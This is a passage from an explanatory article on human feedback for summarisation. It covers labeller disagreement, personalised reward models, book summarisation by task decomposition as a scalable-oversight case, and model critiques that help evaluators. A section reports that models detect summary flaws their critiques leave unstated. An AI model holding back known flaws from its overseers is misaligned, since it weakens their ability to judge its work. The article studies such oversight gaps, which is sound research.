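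The reward models also scored news summaries that experts had rated for four qualities. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings.

| Training data | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
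| No training (ROUGE-1) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Gooding and Mansoor recommend including a range of agreement levels, and the mixture did best on coherence and relevance. But it did much worse than the high-agreement set on factual consistency, which is a serious flaw in a summary. The random set did not have this weakness, although the researchers say its agreement levels were close to the mixture's. With only 2,000 comparisons in each set, some of these differences may be due to chance.

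The poor result for low agreement is easier to explain. When votes split almost evenly, a single label is nearly random, so the reward model can learn little from it. This is true whether the labellers made mistakes or wanted different things, so the study doesn't show which it was.

Finally, the researchers used each reward model to train a small summariser. The mixture reward model produced the highest ROUGE scores before overfitting began, and the low-agreement model produced the lowest. Training with the high-agreement model did not raise ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L. This is weak evidence about quality, because the researchers measured only ROUGE scores and did not ask people to judge the summaries.

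### Reward models for individual labellers

OpenAI's published comparisons include an anonymous identifier for each labeller, so researchers can test whether knowing the labeller improves predictions. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, gave each person a different mixture of the same few basic scores:

score for labeller i = wᵢ₁ R₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂ R₂(x, y) + …

All labellers share the basic scores R₁, R₂ and so on, but each labeller has their own weights w, which add up to 1. If R₁ happened to reward brevity and R₂ coverage, someone who wants short summaries might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The method learns the basic scores and the weights together from the comparisons, so nobody has to decide in advance which qualities matter. For a new labeller, it keeps the basic scores and learns only the weights, which takes few comparisons.

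Bose and colleagues used the 40 labellers who had made at least 50 comparisons. They learned the basic scores from 20 of these labellers and treated the other 20 as new, with 50 comparisons each. With 100 comparisons from each of the first 20, LoRe predicted 65.6% of choices correctly, compared with 60.0% for a single pooled model. With 150, LoRe predicted 66.5% correctly and the pooled model 63.7%. LoRe's advantage halved with the extra data, so part of it may come from learning faster rather than from real differences between labellers.

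An earlier method, *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), found almost no differences between labellers of the Reddit summaries. It described each labeller as a mixture of a few typical people, and its accuracy was 59.3% with one typical person, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. The method can find groups when they exist. It raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.2% in a test where the researchers had added colour filters to images and two groups of users preferred different filters. Chen and colleagues argue that the summary data contain few differences because OpenAI gave labellers a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed with its researchers often enough.

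Results from a more varied group support this. On PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, LoRe was 71.0% accurate, compared with 62.5% for the pooled model. This gap is bigger than the one on the summaries.

More recently, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, added summaries that nobody had judged. Their method learns a labeller's preferences from a few comparisons, guesses which of the other summaries that person would like, and trains on the guesses it is most confident about. This requires scores that are comparable across posts, which ordinary training does not provide. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, as Eisenstein and colleagues did for ensembles. They compared several methods on the same 40 labellers, with 100 comparisons from each of the first 20:

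| Reward model | Accuracy, first 20 labellers | Accuracy, new labellers |
|---|---|---|
| General model, not trained on these labellers | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| One pooled model | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| LoRe | 65.3% | 68.4% |
| MRM | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| PerSPL, comparisons only | 69.5% | 69.7% |
| PerSPL, with unjudged summaries | 70.7% | 70.1% |

(MRM learns a starting point from which a reward model can adapt quickly to each person.)

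The unjudged summaries added only about a point. Without the penalty they did harm, and accuracy for the first 20 labellers fell to 63.7%.

These results are weaker evidence for personal differences than they appear. Without the unjudged summaries, PerSPL has the same structure as LoRe, but it was four points more accurate for the first 20 labellers. Other details of training must explain that gap, which is larger than LoRe's lead over the pooled model. OpenAI's pooled reward model from 2020 also agreed with labellers about 70% of the time, although on different pairs and after training on far more comparisons. Personal reward models may mainly be a way to learn more from little data.

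Knowing what the labellers disagree about would help. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe to separate the parts of a reward that people share from those they differ on, so that researchers can examine each.

### The case for a single standard

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately selected labellers who agreed with them. They defined the task as writing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labellers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. They also specified that a summary's purpose was to convey the post faithfully to someone who could read only the summary.

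Under this definition, a labeller who prefers something else has made an error, which the researchers can correct with training and feedback. They can then check all the comparisons against one standard. This seems reasonable for a short summary with a stated purpose, because a reader who wanted more detail would lose little and could open the post.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. They argued that people from the groups the model affects should help to define good behaviour and work as labellers.

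To show who had shaped their model, they published the results of an anonymous survey, which 21 of their roughly 80 labellers answered. Thirteen were women and eight were men. Nine described themselves as White and five as Southeast Asian. Nine were in their twenties, ten in their thirties or forties, and two in their fifties. The respondents included Americans, Filipinos, and people from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India.

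The survey doesn't show whose preferences the reward model learned. Three quarters of the contractors did not answer, and some labellers made many more comparisons than others. The survey also had no questions about what labellers wanted from a summary, which may have little to do with age or nationality.

Hiring a more varied group of labellers would not be enough if researchers then pooled their choices. In the first example, the 40% were well represented among the labellers but still got almost none of the summaries they wanted. For summaries, a simpler solution is to ask readers what they want. Feng and Jiang trained their product-review summariser on descriptions of shoppers that a language model had written from the shoppers' past reviews, but they designed it to let shoppers state their own priorities when using it. Asking readers works when they know what they want and can say so,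 and when one reader can get a full summary while another gets a short one.

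## Texts too long for a labeller to check

Wu and colleagues asked labellers to read and summarise whole books. Reading a book took more than 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took over an hour more. A labeller who judges someone else's summary skips the writing but still has to read the book. A label on a whole book takes over 50 times as long as one on a short passage. In the time the labellers spent producing about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons for shorter texts, they could have covered at most 2,000 books. Study guides don't provide enough summaries either, since they usually cover only a few hundred famous books.

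Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising a model on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Books are a convenient case for studying it because the main obstacle is the time it takes to read them. Someone who does read the book can say afterwards whether a faster method of supervision worked.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu and colleagues used task decomposition, which means breaking a task into parts until people can judge each part. Christiano and others had tried this in 2018, but only on simple algorithmic problems. For a book, it works as follows:

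1. A program splits the book into passages of about 600 tokens, where possible at chapter or paragraph breaks.
2. The model summarises each passage.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the same model summarises the result.
4. The process repeats with the new summaries until only one is left.

For a typical novel of about 120,000 tokens, this gives four levels:

| Level | Number of summaries | What the model reads for each | Maximum length in tokens |
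|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 |
| 2 | About 20 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 1 | 192 |
| 3 | About 3 | Up to 8 summaries from level 2 | 384 |
| 4 | 1 | All the summaries from level 3 | 384 |

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model, GPT-3, also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. It could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

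Labellers worked on one of these small tasks at a time, either writing a summary or comparing two. The researchers then trained a reward model and a policy much as in the 2020 project. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. At the first level this text came from the book, but at higher levels it was made up of other summaries, so a summary that repeated a mistake from the level below counted as accurate.

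Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to use the lower summaries as an aid and to consult the book when something looked confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because their models could not read enough text at once and because it would have made the labellers' task harder.

To counter the preference for long summaries, the researchers told labellers to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its length, and to choose the one that used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on the quality ratings.

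### Training from the bottom up

From the second level upwards, the model's input is its own summaries, so training that changes how it writes them also changes its later input. A model that has learned to combine an earlier version's summaries may do worse with its own. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, and it gets worse later in the book and at higher levels.

They therefore trained in stages. They began with summaries of the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, because combining summaries that were still poor would waste labellers' time. When those summaries looked reasonable, they added the task of combining them into one. After that, they trained on tasks from the whole book. They moved to each new stage when the model seemed good enough, without a formal rule. Further training on passages generally improved the combined summaries too, presumably because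 the model then had better text to combine.

Each task was a separate episode in reinforcement learning, with its own reward, so the policy got no extra reward for keeping a clue in a passage summary if that clue turned out to be essential at the next level.

### Forty books from 2020

For the final test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. GPT-3's training data was older, so the model could not have seen them. Two labellers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. The two labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better, so people who have read a book can judge summaries of it fairly consistently.

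The best model had 175 billion parameters. Over 5% of its summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that labellers also gave to some human summaries. But on average its summaries were still much worse than the human ones. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation at this size, and less clearly at 6 billion parameters.

A model trained only on the opening passages and the first combined summary did about as well as one trained on the whole book, although those passages make up only about 6% of a typical novel. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, because labels on a small part that people can check improved the model's work on the rest.

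The reason the extra training added nothing is less clear. Labellers agreed less often when the summaries they were judging from were incoherent, so comparisons at the higher levels were probably noisier. During reinforcement learning, passages from the book made up only about a third of the tasks, compared with about nine tenths when summarising a real book. But the last model trained on whole books was worse at every level, including the higher ones, which it had been trained on more. Wu and colleagues could not rule out chance or a bug.

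### What a single passage leaves out

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model saw only the passage and some earlier summaries, and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who saw only the same text might have accepted this. The marriage proposal would then have been part of the text that labellers at the next level treated as correct.

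A mistake like this is at least easy to trace. Anyone who doubts the proposal can follow it down through the levels to the original passage and read a page or two. One way to try to prevent such mistakes is to give the model relevant parts of the source again when it combines summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tests this method and reports that it generally makes the summaries more faithful, but people checked the summaries of only one book because checking more would have cost too much.

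Themes that a book develops gradually are a harder problem. Resentment between two sisters might show only in a short reply in one chapter and an unanswered letter in another. Each detail is too small to include in a summary a fifth or a tenth as long as the passage, so the resentment can disappear at the first level even if it is what the book is about. The same can happen to an early detail in a mystery novel, since its importance may become clear only at the end. No one can trace an omission back through the levels, because the final summary contains no sentence to start from.

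Even important points can be lost when the summaries from one level are summarized at the next. If each of the four levels keeps a given point 80% of the time, the point reaches the final summary only 41% of the time. Labellers rated the summaries of whole books well below those from any single level.

The labellers complained most often that the model mixed up characters, attributing one person's actions to another. They also said that many summaries missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Other summaries read like lists of events. Summaries of the six non-fiction books were rated higher than those of most of the novels, and four of the six were among the five books with the highest average ratings. This may be because non-fiction more often states its main points outright, though six books are weak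 evidence.

### Critiques that help labellers

Decomposition gives labellers less to read. A model can also help them by pointing out what may be wrong with a summary. OpenAI sees both as versions of the same idea, since a person who has chapter summaries can judge a summary of the book much more easily.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested critiques on summaries that answer a question about a text. In one example, the text is a story about a quiet king called Steve who does all the work himself, and the question is about the setting. The summary describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention that the kingdom is in a video game, as the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve", show.

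The researchers collected over 6,000 such questions about more than 2,000 stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. Using only imitation, they trained one model to write the summaries, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw.

In the main experiment, labellers listed as many faults as they could find in a summary. Half the time they also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had planted a subtle flaw.

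| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which labellers found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults found per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Labellers found about 50% more faults with the model's help, and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra faults were minor, and most concerned missing information, but the number of serious faults and the number of inaccuracies they found also rose.

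The first two rows could mean only that labellers accepted petty or mistaken criticism, since they edited just 15% of the critiques they adopted. The planted flaws are better evidence because the people who wrote the misleading summaries knew the flaws and checked the labellers' lists. By their judgement, the share of listed faults that were valid hardly changed. But labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws, even with eight critiques and as much time as they wanted.

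These texts were at most 3,840 tokens long, short enough to read in full, and most labels took ten minutes or less. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a positive result on an easy task might not carry over to a hard one. The method also assumes that a critique is easier to judge than the summary it criticises, but in their data labellers agreed on the more helpful of two critiques only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on the better of two summaries.

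The researchers also did not train a policy on the assisted judgements, leaving later work to test whether doing so improves its summaries. They first tried to help labellers compare summaries, which is what a reward model learns from, but found this harder to work with and switched to listing faults.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

Critiques can help only with the flaws they mention. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model could detect flaws that it did not put into words. They drew two summaries for the same question and chose one of them in two different ways:

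- By detection: they kept the summary to which the model gave the lower probability of having a flaw.
- By critique: the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how serious and valid the critiques were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious one.

Using the model's probabilities that summaries had flaws to choose among them gave better results than using its critiques. The probabilities therefore held information about quality that the critiques left out. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, whose flaws were harder to find. But the gap between detecting flaws and stating them stayed about the same at every model size.

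Part of the gap may come from something other than flaws the model could have described. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the style of a labeller who often writes poor summaries, without detecting any particular mistake. The results also depend on the task. Choosing by critique worked better than choosing by detection when the model had to add large numbers or answer reading questions.

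If the gap is real, a labeller who relies on critiques could approve a summary that the model rates as probably flawed. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a post by a former colleague of the researchers, describes AI help in noticing subtle problems as a critical step in the most realistic current plans for aligning powerful systems. One precaution is to show labellers the model's estimated probability of a flaw as well as its critiques, so that they know to look harder when the probability is high but no critique is convincing.

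### Models that read the whole book

Models no longer need to split a novel into pieces to summarise it. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, gave nine models the full text of 150 novels, the longest of them 488,000 tokens. A person who wants to check a summary still has to read the book.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, avoided paying for the reading by hiring 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. They chose 26 books from 2023 and 2024 because models' training data may include older books and summaries of them. Wu and colleagues had run into this problem earlier, when they changed the characters' names in a Harry Potter book and the model still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort.

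Five models summarised each book. Most still processed it in pieces and merged the results, but Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus could read up to 180,000 tokens at once, enough for most of the novels. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers checked each claim against the book, gave evidence where they could, and commented on each summary as a whole.

| Model | Claims the book supports | False claims | Summaries with important omissions |
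|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 2.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 7.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 11.3% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 11.5% | 65.4% |

(The remaining claims were partly supported or impossible to verify.)

Readers found every claim faithful in only five of the 130 summaries. Most false claims concerned events or the state of a character or relationship, and readers needed indirect reasoning to reject half of them. For example, one summary described a character, Roman Kitt, as under pressure from his father to join the family business, but in the book his father bribes people so that Roman can have his dream job.

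The models wrote these summaries in February 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The cost of checking is more likely to still apply. Each reader took about 11 hours to check five summaries of a book they already knew and earned $200, or $40 per summary. As models improve, a labeller has to do more checking to find each mistake. Mixtral's summaries averaged about three false claims each, so finding each one cost about $13. Claude 3 Opus made about one false claim in every two summaries, which raises the cost to about $80.

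People can check claims about a long text accurately if they have enough time to read it. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), readers of 67 books wrote pairs of claims about them, one true and one false. Other people who had read the same books judged 152 of these claims and gave the expected answer 97.4% of the time. However, the claims were meant to be clear-cut, and many statements in a summary are vaguer.

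The study also helps explain why searching the book is a poor substitute for reading it. Karpinska and colleagues had readers examine 121 of the pairs, and one or two sentences were enough to settle only 12% of them. Another 40% needed a longer passage, and 48% needed reasoning about the whole book. One of Kim and colleagues' readers described the same difficulty. This reader could tell immediately whether a claim about a theme was true, but struggled to find a quotation that proved it.

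Omissions and misplaced emphasis are even harder to see from a summary alone. If both summaries in a comparison neglect the first half of a novel, a labeller who has not read it cannot notice. In 2021, labellers thought that summaries from Wu and colleagues' model gave too much weight to the early parts of a book. Models that read the whole text tend to do the opposite. At least a fifth of the summaries from Claude 3 Opus gave too much weight to the ending. Hicke and colleagues matched each sentence of newer models' summaries to chapters and compared the results with human-written plot summaries from Wikipedia. On a scale from 0 for the start of the book to 1 for the end, the average position was 0.54 for the Wikipedia summaries and 0.57 for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small on average, but it grew with model size and was larger when models had the full text than when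 they had only the title.

### Automatic checks on long texts

Another model might be able to check summaries of books when it is impractical for people to do so. Kim and colleagues' best automatic checker was Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt. It recognised true claims well, but its score for false ones was only 0.58 out of 1, on a measure that falls when a checker misses false claims or rejects true ones.

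*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether newer models, given the text and a summary, can tell if the summary is faithful. The texts are Chinese novels and chapters of English ones. Half of the summaries contain serious errors, so guessing would be right half the time. Some of the errors are models' own mistakes, and the researchers had models insert the others into human summaries.

| Checker | Accuracy at 16,000 tokens | Accuracy at 100,000 tokens |
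|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B, trained on this task | 77.3% | 76.0% |

The test has only 100 summaries at the greatest length, so each figure in the last column could be off by up to about ten points. Still, training raised a small model from chance to the level of much larger ones, and DeepSeek's model did not get worse on longer texts. Automatic checking has therefore improved, and the newest models may do better than those in the table.

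A checker that is right 83% of the time is still hard to rely on when most summaries are good. Suppose one summary in ten has a serious error, and the checker is equally accurate on good and bad ones. Out of 100 summaries, it would catch about eight of the ten bad ones but also reject about 15 of the 90 good ones. About two thirds of its rejections would be wrong, and only someone who knew the book could tell which. Checkers in *LongNovel* commonly made this kind of mistake, rejecting a correct generalisation because its wording differed from the text.

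Models can also judge the overall quality of a summary. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 both wrote and judged the summaries, which let the researchers look for bias towards a model's own work. This test can't reveal mistakes that both models share. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models judged faithfulness about as well as people in some studies, but that in others their judgements had no significant relation to human ones.

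### When people trust the helper too much

Labellers could use a model's help and still make the decision themselves, as in the experiment with critiques. But people may accept the model's output, especially when they know it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that most people could not answer without specialist knowledge.

In the first study, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. The arguments improved their accuracy on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, but not overall. In the second study, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and some also had its guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the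 answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people using a language model had done better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not.

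None of these experiments used summaries. Saunders and colleagues' labellers had a short text they could check a critique against. A labeller who has not read the novel is closer to Recchia and colleagues' participants. That labeller can still easily check a critique that cites a single page, but not a claim that the summary misrepresents the heroine.

Help from a model can also make labellers agree for the wrong reason. In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial covered only one paper, so it is weak evidence. The critique may have helped all four people see the same real faults, or it may have anchored their ratings, and their closer agreement is consistent with both. Since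 2019 researchers have used agreement between labellers as a basic check on the quality of comparisons. Agreement is a much weaker check when all the labellers have read the same critique, because a mistake in it can mislead them all in the same way.
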